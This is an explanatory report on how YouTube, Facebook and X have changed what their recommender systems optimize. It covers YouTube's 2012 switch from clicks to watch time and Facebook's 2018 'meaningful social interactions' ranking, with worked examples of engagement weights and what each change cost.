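# When platforms changed what their recommenders optimize after visible harm

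## What does a recommender optimize, and what counts as changing it?

A recommender is the software that selects and orders the videos or posts a user sees on a platform such as YouTube, Facebook, TikTok or X. Amazon ran the first widely known one in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000, according to Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). Social media companies adopted the technique mainly in the 2010s. YouTube reported in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) that recommendations drive more viewing on its platform than subscriptions or search. Engineers build each recommender to maximize a measurable quantity, called its objective, such as clicks or watch time (the time users spend watching videos).

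Several times since 2012, a platform has changed its recommender's objective after the harm or failure caused by the old one became visible. These episodes matter to AI safety because they test whether people correct an optimizer once its failures are plain. Recommenders are optimizers that already act on billions of people while their makers watch the results.

### From candidates to a ranked feed

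The basic design of the large platforms' recommenders is known, though the companies keep many details private. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes it using company posts, engineers' papers, journalism and leaked documents. Moderation filters first remove forbidden items and flag doubtful ones. A fast, rough model then cuts what may be millions of items to around 500 candidates. On a feed of friends' posts, the candidates are mostly whatever those friends have posted since the last visit. A slower, more accurate model scores each candidate, and a last pass reorders the top of the list so that one author or news story does not fill the screen.

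The objective sits in the scoring step. For each candidate, models trained on past behaviour estimate the probability that this particular user will like it, comment on it, share it and so on. The general name for such recorded behaviour is engagement. The ranking score, the number that decides the order, is usually a weighted sum of these predictions:

ranking score = w₁ × Pr(like) + w₂ × Pr(comment) + w₃ × Pr(share) + …

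Machine-learning models estimate the probabilities. People usually set the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, which determine how much a comment counts relative to a like, but some companies use a second algorithm to tune them towards a broader goal, such as keeping users on the platform.

Twitter was the first major platform to publish its formula, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted at the time. Its successor X released a newer version in August 2026. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists the main weights as 0.5 for a like, about 1 for a repost, 4 for a follow, 5 for a reply, and 20 for copying a post's link to share it elsewhere.

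*A Like Is Worth 0.5* (2026), a walk through X's code, explains that the weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, and that no term counts the likes or reports a post has already collected. People often misread such weights. One false claim was that a single report cancels 468 likes, because a report has a weight of minus 234 and a like has a weight of 0.5. Reports are rare, so their predicted probability is tiny and needs a large weight to have much effect. If a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it (invented figures), the like adds 0.05 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.023.

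*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes a YouTube ranker that predicts clicks, watching, likes and dismissals. The ranker combines these predictions by "weighted multiplication" rather than addition, with weights that engineers tune by hand. As with addition, the order of the videos depends on which behaviours enter the formula and how heavily each one counts.

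Engineers decide whether to keep a change largely by A/B test. They give the new version to a randomly chosen group of users and compare that group with everyone else, for instance on how many open the app on a given day. Narayanan illustrates the method's limits with four imaginary people who quit an app. The first finds the recommendations dull, and the second enjoys them but feels bad after two hours of scrolling. Tests of ordinary length are good at detecting both problems. The third decides after six months that the app has been of no lasting use. By then the company has made many other changes, so nobody can tell which one caused the person to quit. Companies occasionally run tests long enough to detect slow effects. Facebook, for example, found that extra notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. The fourth has no complaint about their own feed but leaves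 because of press reports that the app harms democracy. No A/B test can measure such harm, because it affects both groups alike, as well as people who never installed the app.

### Why every objective is a proxy

A company wants revenue, loyal users, and perhaps a healthy public sphere. These goals don't help a computer choose the next post, because nobody can trace a year's revenue back to one recommendation. But a platform can measure engagement with every post within seconds, so engagement serves as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the platform or its users want.

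The trouble is that the same behaviour can have quite different causes. A person may finish a video out of enjoyment, out of fear, or to check whether it is true, and watch time alone cannot reliably separate these, as Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, points out. *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) turns the problem into an equation. For any item and any one behaviour, the prediction y is a sum of four parts:

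y = v + b + ξ + e

Here v is the item's true value, meaning how the user would judge it on reflection. The term b is the user's bias towards that behaviour with that item, ξ is noise from limited data, and e is the producer's effort to induce the behaviour. Users want v, but the recommender can measure only y. Weights matter because b, ξ and e differ in size between behaviours. For example, a lurid thumbnail can get someone to click far more easily than it can keep them watching for twenty minutes.

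The term e also explains why a good proxy can become less accurate. Once producers learn that replies carry a heavy weight, they have a reason to solicit them, and replies become a weaker measure of value. X seems to have had this problem. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's reading of the company's code, Mick (2026) reports new labels for posts that push people to reply and a rule that stops counting predicted replies to those posts. Mick could not confirm that the rule was switched on.

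*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* provides direct evidence of a gap between what engagement measures and what users want. It found that users did not prefer the political tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking picked for them. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) offers a reason: behavioural signals disproportionately record fast, emotional reactions, so models trained on them learn what people react to rather than what they would choose after thought.

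A platform cannot simply drop proxies, because a recommender has to order items by something. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) observe in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* that a rule against promoting false news doesn't determine which of the remaining stories to promote. Asking users what they value produces another proxy, since people rarely answer surveys and sometimes give high ratings to things that are bad for them or for others. A correction therefore either replaces one imperfect measure with another or adjusts the existing one.

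### Five kinds of change

According to *What are you optimizing for?* (2021), a company usually makes such corrections by naming an outcome it cares about, finding a metric for it, and using the metric to adjust what people see. The adjustment can take five forms.

The most thorough way to change a recommender is to replace its target. YouTube did this in 2012, when it switched from optimizing clicks to watch time. The models, candidates and tests may all remain in place after such a change, but they are now used for a different goal.

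Reweighting keeps the same signals and changes how much each one counts, as when Facebook in 2020 cut the weight of a reshare from 30 times that of a like to 1.5 times. Much reweighting is maintenance rather than correction. If designers make the like button bigger, Thorburn and colleagues note, people press it more readily and each like means less, so the weight has to change for likes to have the same influence as before. Published weights also need careful reading, because only the ratios between weights affect the order in a weighted sum. Mick records that X's weight for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in December, but the weight of a like also rose, from 0.5 to 0.708. The penalty therefore fell from the equivalent of about 86 likes to 79, assuming the two August figures come from the same release.

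A platform can also demote a class of content, leaving it on the platform but showing it to fewer people. Classifiers estimate how likely an item is to belong to the class, and the ranking formula lowers the item's score accordingly. The formula scores everything else as before. Since 2019, YouTube has demoted what it calls borderline content, videos that come close to breaking its rules but don't.

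Predicted survey answers give a recommender information that behaviour does not contain. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Most people never fill in a survey, so the company trains a model to predict how they would have answered and holds back some real answers to test it.

The remaining option is to limit use of the recommender without changing how it ranks posts. Article 38 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which Trattner discusses, obliges the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. One way to comply is a non-personalized feed that shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order. Curfews and daily time caps also leave the ranking unchanged. A user who never opens the settings, or who returns after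 the curfew, still gets a feed optimized for the same objective as before.

### Three invented videos

This example uses invented numbers to show how much these changes can differ in effect. Video A has a misleading thumbnail, B is a long conspiracy film and C is a tutorial. The share rated highly is the fraction of a video's viewing time that comes from people who would give it four or five stars.

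| | A: misleading thumbnail | B: conspiracy film | C: tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Minutes watched per click | 0.5 | 12 | 8 |
| Expected watch time (minutes) | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Share rated highly | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Expected time rated highly (minutes) | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Watch-time score with B cut to a tenth | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.48 |

A recommender that maximizes clicks ranks A, the clickbait, first. If its target is changed to expected watch time, which is the click chance multiplied by the minutes watched per click, A drops to last and B, a conspiracy film, ranks first.

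Reweighting cannot put the tutorial, C, first, because neither clicks nor expected minutes measure what sets it apart. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the two. For C to beat B, a click must weigh more than 12 times as much as a minute, but for C to beat A, it must weigh less than about 2.7 times as much. No positive weights satisfy both conditions.

The survey answer supplies that fact and ranks C first, but only because B's audience is lukewarm. If people who rated B highly accounted for more than 72% of its viewing time, B would rank first again, and conspiracy films have devoted viewers. YouTube acknowledges this, giving the example of people who say they are very satisfied by videos claiming that the Earth is flat.

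A penalty requires a classifier that recognizes B, but it does not depend on what the audience thinks. Cutting B's score to a tenth drops it below even A, and any cut of more than a fifth would put C first. An outside limit, such as a one-hour cap on daily use, changes nothing in the table, so B still ranks first whenever the feed is open.

### Whose harm, and how to judge a repair

The example also mixes up harms that companies have very different reasons to fix. A's thumbnail annoys people, which harms the product. A company that ignores this can expect to lose viewers, so both self-interest and A/B test results favour fixing it. Harm to users is harder to see in the figures, because someone who loses sleep to a feed, or feels worse for it, may still use it every day. Harm to society reaches people outside the audience. Narayanan's example is election misinformation, which its consumers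 may love. Narayanan also argues that feeds weaken institutions such as journalism and science by rewarding work for reasons unrelated to those institutions' own standards of quality. B could do this kind of harm while its viewers, ratings and watch time all looked healthy. The categories overlap, and companies have an interest in describing a social harm as a product flaw that they were going to fix anyway.

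For each correction, this report examines what prompted the company to act and what it gave up. The prompt could be the company's own measurements, a newspaper investigation, a leak, advertisers' concerns or a judge's ruling. The report also considers timing, since a company may know of a harm for years before it acts. Losses are counted in views, time spent or revenue, along with whether they lasted.

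Completeness, meaning how much of the problem went away, is the hardest to establish. Companies choose which figures to publish, and a figure for the fall in recommended views of one class of video excludes views that came through search or subscriptions, as well as videos the classifier missed. The main check on these figures is the audit, a study that measures a recommender's output from outside the company, often with automated accounts. Auditors can see what a feed offers such an account, but usually not what real people watch.

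## Why did YouTube replace clicks with watch time in 2012, and what did it cost?

When Cristos Goodrow took charge of search and recommendations at YouTube in early 2011, the recommender was optimized for clicks. Machine learning had made it good at getting them, and view counts were climbing. But according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015), which draws on an interview with Goodrow, the team noticed that many users hopped quickly from video to video instead of finishing longer ones. Someone looking for footage of a recent fight might click on a thumbnail of a punch, find a man in a living room talking about the punch, and go back to try another video. Each failed attempt added a view, so view counts rose even when users struggled to find what they wanted.

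In September 2011 Goodrow sent YouTube's leaders an email with the subject line "Watch time, and only watch time". He proposed that, other things being equal, the company should aim to increase the time people spent watching. The argument lasted six months, as he and Susan Wojcicki, YouTube's chief executive from 2014, recall in *Stretch*, a chapter of John Doerr's management book *Measure What Matters* (2018). On 15 March 2012 YouTube launched a version of its recommender that optimized for watch time.

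YouTube publicly explained the change that August in a post for video creators. It wrote that its search and suggestions had been rewarding videos that attracted clicks rather than those that held viewers, and added, "Cleavage thumbnails, anyone?" YouTube said it now favoured videos that lengthened the whole viewing session, including whatever the user watched afterwards.

YouTube changed what its recommender maximized but kept using clicks, which remained useful evidence of what someone might watch. In its 2021 account, YouTube says that it "added in" watch time and lists clicks among the signals it still uses.

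### Annoyed viewers or a failing metric?

The old recommender was good at generating views, but views no longer reflected anything viewers valued. YouTube found this in its own data, and none of the accounts mentions a press scandal, a regulator or an advertiser pushing for the change. It made the change fairly quickly, within about a year of Goodrow's arrival.

Nearly everything known about the decision comes from Goodrow, who proposed it and told the story after it had worked. Yet his account gives at least as much weight to growth as to misled viewers. YouTube had worked out how to make money but not how to increase its viewership, and the chapter introduces watch time as the answer to that business problem.

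Goodrow's main example in the internal debate was a user who searches for how to tie a bow tie. One video teaches the knot in a minute. Another lasts ten minutes, is full of jokes, and may or may not teach the user to tie one. Engineers from Google Search wanted to rank the short video first, but Goodrow wanted the long one first. He argued that YouTube's job was "to keep people engaged and hanging out with us", and that viewers were happier "by definition" watching even two minutes of the long video than all of the short one.

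This is an odd argument for a change meant to stop recommendations from misleading people. The fight fan and the person with the bow tie can both fail to get what they searched for, but only the fight fan gives up on the video. So YouTube was trying to reduce abandonment. Misleading thumbnails were a major cause of it, and a company spokeswoman later gave them as the reason for the switch, according to *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019). But a video could also waste a person's time without being abandoned, and the new target did not penalize that.

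Watch time also suited advertising, though not at first. At the time, YouTube showed ads only before a video began, so fewer starts meant fewer ads, and Goodrow warned colleagues to expect a "significant money hit". But he told Business Insider that a longer view gave YouTube more chance to insert an ad partway through, and that more time on the site meant more ads overall. The August post promised video makers more revenue for the same reason. Bloomberg's 2019 investigation, printed in the Daily Herald as *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*, reported that YouTube concluded in 2012 that the more people watched, the more ads it could run.

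None of these sources gives a figure for the revenue lost or later gained. YouTube deserves some credit for accepting an expected short-term loss, but it thought the new target would please viewers, grow the audience and sell more advertising. We can therefore learn little from the episode about what a company will do when those aims conflict.

### What the switch cost

Daily views immediately fell by about 20%. "Everybody was going to have a heart attack!" Goodrow told Business Insider. He described swinging between pride and panic until the data showed that just as many people were visiting and were watching for longer.

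Some creators lost more than others. Popular creators, and those whose videos people watched to the end, saw little change. Others phoned YouTube to say that something must be broken. One had quit a job to make what Goodrow calls misleading videos and could no longer pay the mortgage. YouTube has not said how many creators lost income or how much they lost. Some of them presumably made short, honest videos that earned little watch time, but the published accounts don't mention any.

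The fall in views did not last. Wojcicki and Goodrow report that daily views "soared in parallel" with watch time over the next four years.

Press reports from 2012 give a larger drop, but much of it came before the switch on 15 March. MediaPost's *As Views Plummet, YouTube Focuses on Engagement* (2012), summarizing a report in the trade magazine Ad Age, put the decline at 28% since December and called it an expected side effect. The market research firm Comscore counted 21.9 billion video views on Google's sites, mainly YouTube, in the United States in December 2011. The count fell to 18.6 billion in January, as International Business Times reported. Comscore's release for April 2012 covers the first full month after the switch.

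| Google's sites, United States | December 2011 | April 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers (millions) | 157.2 | 157.7 |
| Video views (billions) | 21.9 | 17.0 |
| Minutes per viewer in the month | 472 | 432 |
| Minutes per view (calculated) | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Total minutes, billions (calculated) | 74 | 68 |

People were watching fewer videos for longer, as YouTube intended. But total American viewing time was about 8% lower in April than in December, while YouTube said in August that viewing time across the site had risen immediately after the change. Both can be true, because YouTube was describing the whole site in the days around the change, and viewing varies with the season. VideoNuze's *YouTube's Monthly Time Per Viewer Has Been a Roller Coaster Ride* used Comscore's figures to track time per viewer, which rose from 418 minutes in February 2012 to a peak of 525 in July, then fell to 419 by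 September. That was 10.9% more than in September 2011, but time per viewer across all the video sites Comscore tracked had grown by 19.8%. The outside data therefore show no jump in viewing time that can clearly be attributed to the new objective.

Accounts of the change often cite a much larger increase. Business Insider, crediting Adweek, wrote that average watch time rose from one minute to four in the year to May 2012. This looks like a misreading of the Ad Age report. 1x57's blog post *YouTube is dropping in monthly views* quotes the report as saying that the average view "has grown a full minute to four minutes", which means it rose from three minutes, not one. Softpedia (2012) gives averages of 2.96 minutes in March 2011, 3.39 in January 2012 and 3.95 at the latest count, so almost half of the one-minute rise came before the switch.

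The same caution applies to a claim in MediaPost's summary that minutes spent on YouTube grew by 57% in the year to March 2012. The new recommender had been running for only about the last two weeks of that period.

### How a model predicts watch time

YouTube has not published the 2012 code. The documented system is a later neural network that, according to Bloomberg, began selecting recommendations in 2015. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes a ranking stage that estimates the expected watch time of an impression, which is one showing of a video's thumbnail to one user. Most impressions lead to no click and so to no watch time, and the estimate has to include those in its average.

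The method is a modified form of logistic regression, a standard way to predict yes-or-no outcomes such as whether a user will click. Logistic regression can express its prediction as odds, meaning the chance of a click divided by the chance of no click. Suppose 1,000 impressions of a video produce 20 clicks. An ordinary model with no other information would learn odds of 20/980, or about 0.020.

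To predict watch time instead, the engineers change how much each example counts in training. A clicked impression counts in proportion to the minutes the user then watched, and an unclicked one counts as one. If the 20 clicks led to 60 minutes of viewing in total, the learned odds become

60 / 980 = 0.061

The true average is 60 minutes over 1,000 impressions, or 0.060 minutes per impression. A model built to predict clicks now closely estimates watch time.

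The general formula shows when this works. For N impressions, k of them clicked, with Tᵢ minutes watched after click i:

learned odds = ΣTᵢ / (N − k) = (ΣTᵢ / N) × 1 / (1 − P)

Here ΣTᵢ / N is the true expected watch time and P = k/N is the share of impressions that people click. When P is small, 1/(1 − P) is close to 1 and the error hardly matters. The estimate is about 2% too high at a click rate of 2%, but it would be 25% too high at a click rate of 20%, and the method would then noticeably favour videos with tempting thumbnails. In use, the network makes a separate estimate for each user and video, using data about both. It outputs the logarithm of the odds, so the system exponentiates this to get the predicted watch time.

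A second invented video is clickbait. Its thumbnail gets 60 clicks per 1,000 impressions, but viewers leave after half a minute on average, for a total of 30 minutes watched. A model trained on clicks alone ranks it above the first video, with odds of 60/940 = 0.064 against 0.020. Weighting the clicks by watch time lowers its score to 30/940 = 0.032, against 0.061 for the first video, which now ranks higher.

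Optimizing for watch time protects only partly against misleading thumbnails, which still help a video unless viewers leave soon enough to cancel out the extra clicks. Expected watch time rises with the click rate, so a thumbnail that triples clicks also triples expected watch time if viewers stay as long. The first video holds viewers for three minutes per click, and the second would overtake it by holding them for about one.

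The 2016 method also credits an impression only with time spent on that video, whereas YouTube's 2012 post referred to the whole session. Engineers had little say over the target. When someone at a 2017 conference asked how the team decided what to aim for, Covington replied, "Product tells us that we want to increase this metric ..."

### A billion hours a day

Eight months after the switch, watch time became the whole company's goal. At a leadership meeting in November 2012, YouTube's managers announced that they wanted users to watch a billion hours a day, about ten times the level at the time. They chose the end of 2016 as the deadline partly because 2015 seemed too soon and 2017 "sounded weird". They noted that a billion hours was less than 20% of the time the world spent watching television. According to The Information, managers told employees that the target would matter more than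 other metrics, including revenue, and would guide every major decision.

According to Wojcicki and Goodrow, Goodrow, whose name stood beside the goal at every weekly staff meeting, had promised to resign if YouTube missed it. Engineers looked for changes that might add as little as 0.2% to watch time, and found around 150 in 2016 alone. If each added only 0.2% and the gains compounded, they would have raised watch time by about 35%. YouTube reached a billion hours in the autumn of 2016, ahead of schedule. It is unclear how much of the growth came from the recommender, because YouTube was also gaining users. Wojcicki says that, based on its research, YouTube saw more potential in new viewers than in getting teenage boys to watch twice as much.

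The goal also changed how YouTube fixed other problems. Once it was in place, Goodrow writes, "we never did anything without measuring impact on watch time". If a change threatened to slow progress toward the goal, the team estimated by how much and built agreement inside the company before going ahead. Wojcicki calls the goal "a religion at YouTube, to the exclusion of nearly all else", and feared that it could do damage if managers handled it badly.

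YouTube sometimes approved changes that reduced watch time. In 2015 it stopped recommending tabloid-style videos, such as one called "World's Worst Parents" with a thumbnail of a baby in a pot on a stove. After three weeks, watch time was down by half a percent. YouTube kept the change, and after about three months watch time had passed its old level. A team that judged the change by a three-week test alone would have dropped it. The decision is to YouTube's credit, but the chapter gives no example of a fix that permanently lowered watch time.

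Employees also told Bloomberg about two proposals that YouTube rejected. Before leaving in 2016, Google privacy engineer Yonatan Zunger suggested that YouTube leave up videos that came close to breaking its rules but stop recommending them. The proposal reached the head of YouTube policy. YouTube rejected it, but adopted much the same idea in 2019. In February 2018, after a video calling survivors of a school shooting "crisis actors" spread on YouTube's trending page, policy staff proposed limiting recommendations on that page to vetted news sources. Management refused. The person who described this did not know why, but recalled that YouTube was trying to increase news viewing at the time.

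Bloomberg interviewed more than twenty current and recent employees, most of them anonymously, and reported that leaders had been unwilling to act for fear of hurting engagement. YouTube disputed that it put engagement above everything else. The reasons for the individual refusals are mostly unknown, so the refusals are weaker evidence about the billion-hour goal than Goodrow's and Wojcicki's description of it. A former senior manager gave a less sinister explanation that fits both accounts, saying that staff were "so in the weeds" chasing their targets and more use of the site that they may never have looked beyond those aims.

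YouTube also considered a plan, called Project Bean, to pay creators according to how many people watched their videos and for how long, whether or not ads ran on them. The plan was partly meant to help makers of sex education and music videos that big advertisers avoided, but it would also have rewarded videos that became popular by provoking outrage. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, rejected it in October 2017. Two people told Bloomberg that Pichai feared it would feed people more of what they already believed, while another said the payment system was too complicated.

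### What the new target left in place

The switch clearly reduced the reward for tricking people into a click they regretted within seconds. The phone calls from angry creators are good evidence of that, since they had every reason to notice. It is unclear how much clickbait disappeared, because YouTube published no count of misleading thumbnails before and after the switch. Plenty evidently survived three years of ranking by watch time, since Goodrow credits the 2015 demotion of tabloid videos with cutting down on clickbait.

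Within months, some creators had shortened their videos so that viewers would finish a larger share of them, and others had padded theirs to collect more minutes, according to the August 2012 post. YouTube told both groups that these tactics could backfire and that they should make videos people wanted to watch, advice that assumes the videos people keep watching are the ones worth making.

Critics inside and outside the company told Bergen and Shaw that watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. In early 2018, according to Bloomberg, one YouTube employee grouped far-right videos into a hypothetical category and found that its engagement was comparable to that of music, sports and gaming. A person familiar with the executive team did not recall seeing the exercise, and a YouTube spokeswoman said that extreme content generally does not perform well on the platform. YouTube has not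 released the data that would show how well such videos performed.

It is also unclear whether maximizing clicks would have done any better. Lurid titles attract clicks as well as attention, so a recommender that kept maximizing clicks through the 2016 US election might have promoted much the same political videos. The stronger criticism of watch time is that YouTube neglected other problems. The new objective solved the problem the engineers were working on, and rapid growth then made it look like a good overall measure. The 2016 paper discusses suppressing clickbait but, as Bloomberg points out, doesn't mention misinformation, extremism or disturbing videos for children.

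Google's standing reply is that longer viewing is a sign of satisfaction. In the August 2012 post, it wrote that if people watch more, "it signals to us that they're happier". In *You know what's cool?*, the post that celebrated the billion hours, Goodrow called watch time a better guide than views to whether someone "really enjoyed" a video. The comparison with views is convincing, since a person who stays for twenty minutes has usually found more in a video than one who leaves after five seconds. But it doesn't follow that the person would have been better off watching for forty minutes.

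The company has since conceded part of this. At the end of the 2018 chapter, Wojcicki asks which of two ten-minute videos makes a viewer happier, and says YouTube began factoring satisfaction into its recommendations as early as 2015. In 2021, YouTube wrote that "not all watchtime is equal" as part of its case for a survey measure it calls valued watch time. Goodrow gave the example of staying up late watching random videos.

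In February 2026, Goodrow faced questions about the billion-hour watch time goal in a Los Angeles trial over whether social media platforms had addicted and harmed a young user. "YouTube is not designed to maximize time," he testified, as Dawn reported. He defended the goal as a measure of value to users, according to Dinzeo (2026) in *YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial*. Channels Television's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026) reports that he said relentless scrolling would count as a failure. YouTube is appealing the verdict, as Huamani (2026) reports in *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn't a social media platform*.

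The testimony may accurately describe the present system, which uses survey answers and demotes some videos that people would happily watch. But it is hard to reconcile with what YouTube did from 2012 to 2016. By Goodrow's own account, the company launched a "watch-time-optimized" recommender and then measured every change against a target for hours watched.

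## Did Facebook's 2018 change to its feed repair the harm or create a new one?

On 11 January 2018, Facebook announced that its News Feed, the ranked list of posts on the app's main screen, would favour posts that led people to interact with friends, family and groups. It expected the change to reduce the time people spent on its site. The new target was "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, a weighted count of comments, reactions, shares and similar actions.

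Outsiders know how MSI worked mainly because Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed more than 1,300 internal documents in 2021. Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues have published many of them, with redactions, in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*. The public knows the rest only through reporters' accounts. The documents are memos, research notes and staff arguments, so they record both what employees measured and what they only suspected.

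### Why Facebook wanted more conversation

Facebook said it made the change for its users' well-being. A month earlier, two of its researchers had written in *Hard Questions* (Ginsberg and Burke, 2017) that people who spend a lot of time reading posts without interacting report feeling worse afterwards. *Is Spending Time on Social Media Bad for Us?* (McIntyre, 2017) quotes one of their examples, an experiment that randomly assigned University of Michigan students either to read Facebook for ten minutes or to post or talk to friends there. The readers were in a worse mood at the end of the day. *Facebook Admits Social Media Can Harm Your Mental Health* (Morris, 2017) reported that direct contact with close friends, however, could improve well-being.

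Facebook changed its feed amid complaints that social media made people feel depressed and isolated, according to Ortutay (2018) in *Facebook edits feeds to bring less news, more sharing*. The company also faced criticism in Washington over Russia's use of the platform during the 2016 election. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told investors in January 2018 that false, sensational and polarizing news had spread on the platform.

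Facebook also had a commercial reason for the change, according to internal documents described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). Comments, likes and reshares fell through 2017, and people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. Staff feared that users would eventually leave. They never worked out why activity was falling, but concluded that professional video was probably part of the problem. In a training video, one employee said that Facebook had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies, and that people would "probably leave the app if it's bad for them".

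Both motives called for less passive video and more conversation, so it's impossible to tell from the launch alone which mattered more. According to an internal note described in Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* for CNN, News Feed's managers chose the new goal in November 2017, while engagement was falling. *Hard Questions* came out a month later, but Moira Burke, who co-wrote it, had studied the internet's effects on people for more than a decade, so the research wasn't an afterthought.

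### The 50 million hours

Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice. Soon afterwards, on 31 January 2018, Facebook said it had cut the time people spent on the platform by roughly 50 million hours a day, which seemed to measure that sacrifice. Huddleston (2018), in *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes*, attributed the fall to the new priority for friends and family.

The fall in usage came before the January announcement, so it is a mistake to attribute it to the change announced then. Facebook (2018) tied the figure to changes made "last quarter", the final three months of 2017, to show fewer viral videos. Reuters' *Facebook forecasts rising ad sales despite dip in usage* also dated the fall to before the announcement. The two changes had the same purpose, however, and Zuckerberg described them together.

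Facebook's *META Q4 2017 Earnings Call* puts the loss at about 5% of time spent. A loss of about 50 million hours a day therefore implies that people had been spending about a billion hours a day on Facebook. The average loss across 1.4 billion daily users was about two minutes a day, out of 43. The changes also contributed to a drop of 700,000 daily users in the United States and Canada.

The change reduced the time people spent on Facebook, but the lost hours were among its least profitable. David Wehner, the finance chief, told investors that passive video earned less for the time people spent on it. Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, said that people who interact with friends and family see more posts, which creates more chances to show ads. She described the effect on revenue as "certainly not clearly negative".

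Facebook gave investors no comparable figure for MSI. Hagey and Horwitz report that internal tests in August 2018 showed a decline in time on the platform, but also that comments were falling more slowly and the number of daily users had mostly improved. According to a later internal note described by Metz, MSI increased revenue, daily users and the time people spent looking at their feeds. The two accounts seem to conflict on time, but both could be right if people spent longer in the feed and less time elsewhere on Facebook, such as watching video. Either way, the company gained more than it had led the public to expect.

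In April 2018 Facebook found that optimizing its feed for "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) was reducing daily use on Android phones in India. By the end of September it had identified 11 countries where it mixed MSI with more video. By early 2019 the ranking team had concluded that optimizing for MSI no longer increased how often people opened the app.

Publishers fared worse. Comscore measured traffic declines of 13% at BuzzFeed, 12% at ABC News, 46% at Breitbart and 53% at the local news forum Topix between the second half of 2017 and the first half of 2018. These declines reflect more than one ranking change, but Topix's former chief executive told the Journal that Facebook had been its main source of visitors. Facebook had warned publishers to expect losses.

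### Thirty points for a comment

The team chose the goal in November and then had little more than a month to decide how many likes a comment was worth. Metz describes an internal note of 21 December 2017 that gives the values for the first half of 2018.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
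| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz give the same values except for event replies, which they put at 5 points for some and 30 for others. "Significant" meant having at least five different tokens (roughly, words), but a message or reshare also qualified if it had a photo or video. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on the two people's relationship, which was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A significant comment from a stranger therefore earned 9 points.

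The points measured past interactions, so to order a feed, the recommender had to predict which posts would produce more of them, using the kind of weighted sum described earlier. A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN that MSI wasn't a "sea change", because the old ranking already used likes, comments and shares. The company had run three tests on some of its users before the launch.

Facebook set the weights partly from a survey that asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. It also ran experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts their authors would write. A high weight could therefore mean that people valued an interaction or that it made them post more. Many people in the survey put a low value on having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with enough added text received the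 maximum weight.

Zuckerberg had told investors that Facebook would measure the interactions people said were meaningful, including conversations away from its apps. MSI instead counted comments regardless of tone, so an insult with five different words earned as many points as a message of condolence. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society pointed out to CNN that the note did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

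The research on passive use doesn't fill this gap. It supports talking to friends, but someone who silently reads an argument between other people is still a passive user. A post can get many comments even when most people who see it only read it.

### Credit for reshares still to come

Facebook also ranked posts by what they might set off among other people. "Downstream MSI" credited a post with the comments and shares that the model expected it to collect as people passed it on. Facebook's exact formula is not public, but a simple version would be:

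score = direct points + Pr(reshare) × expected points after the reshare

A post's direct points are the sum of the weighted predictions for the person looking at the feed. Suppose this person has a 30% chance of liking a cousin's holiday photo and a 2% chance of writing a long comment on it. With these invented probabilities and the launch weights, the photo scores (0.3 × 1) + (0.02 × 30) = 0.9 points, and nobody is likely to reshare it.

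The other candidate is a political accusation. The same person has a 10% chance of liking it, a 1% chance of writing a long comment and a 2% chance of resharing it without text. That gives 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.5 direct points, so the photo ranks first. But if the model predicts that a reshare will produce another 40 points from other people, the downstream term adds 0.02 × 40 = 0.8, which raises the accusation's score to 1.3 and puts it above the photo.

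After the change, a post making an accusation could rank higher because the user might help spread it, even if the user had shown no more interest in it than before. This mattered because Facebook's researchers found misinformation, toxicity and violent content "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

### What staff, publishers and parties saw

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, emailed a senior Facebook official to say that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. His example was the BuzzFeed article "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with one another about race. Articles on self-care and animals reached few readers. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

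BuzzFeed had reason to complain because it had lost traffic, but Facebook's own staff found a similar pattern. That November, a researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. The researcher then checked 13 other popular publishers and sites and found that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed. These findings suggest that a system that rewarded comments would give publishers a reason to start quarrels. They do not show that MSI caused people to click more on links with negative comments, since people may always have done so.

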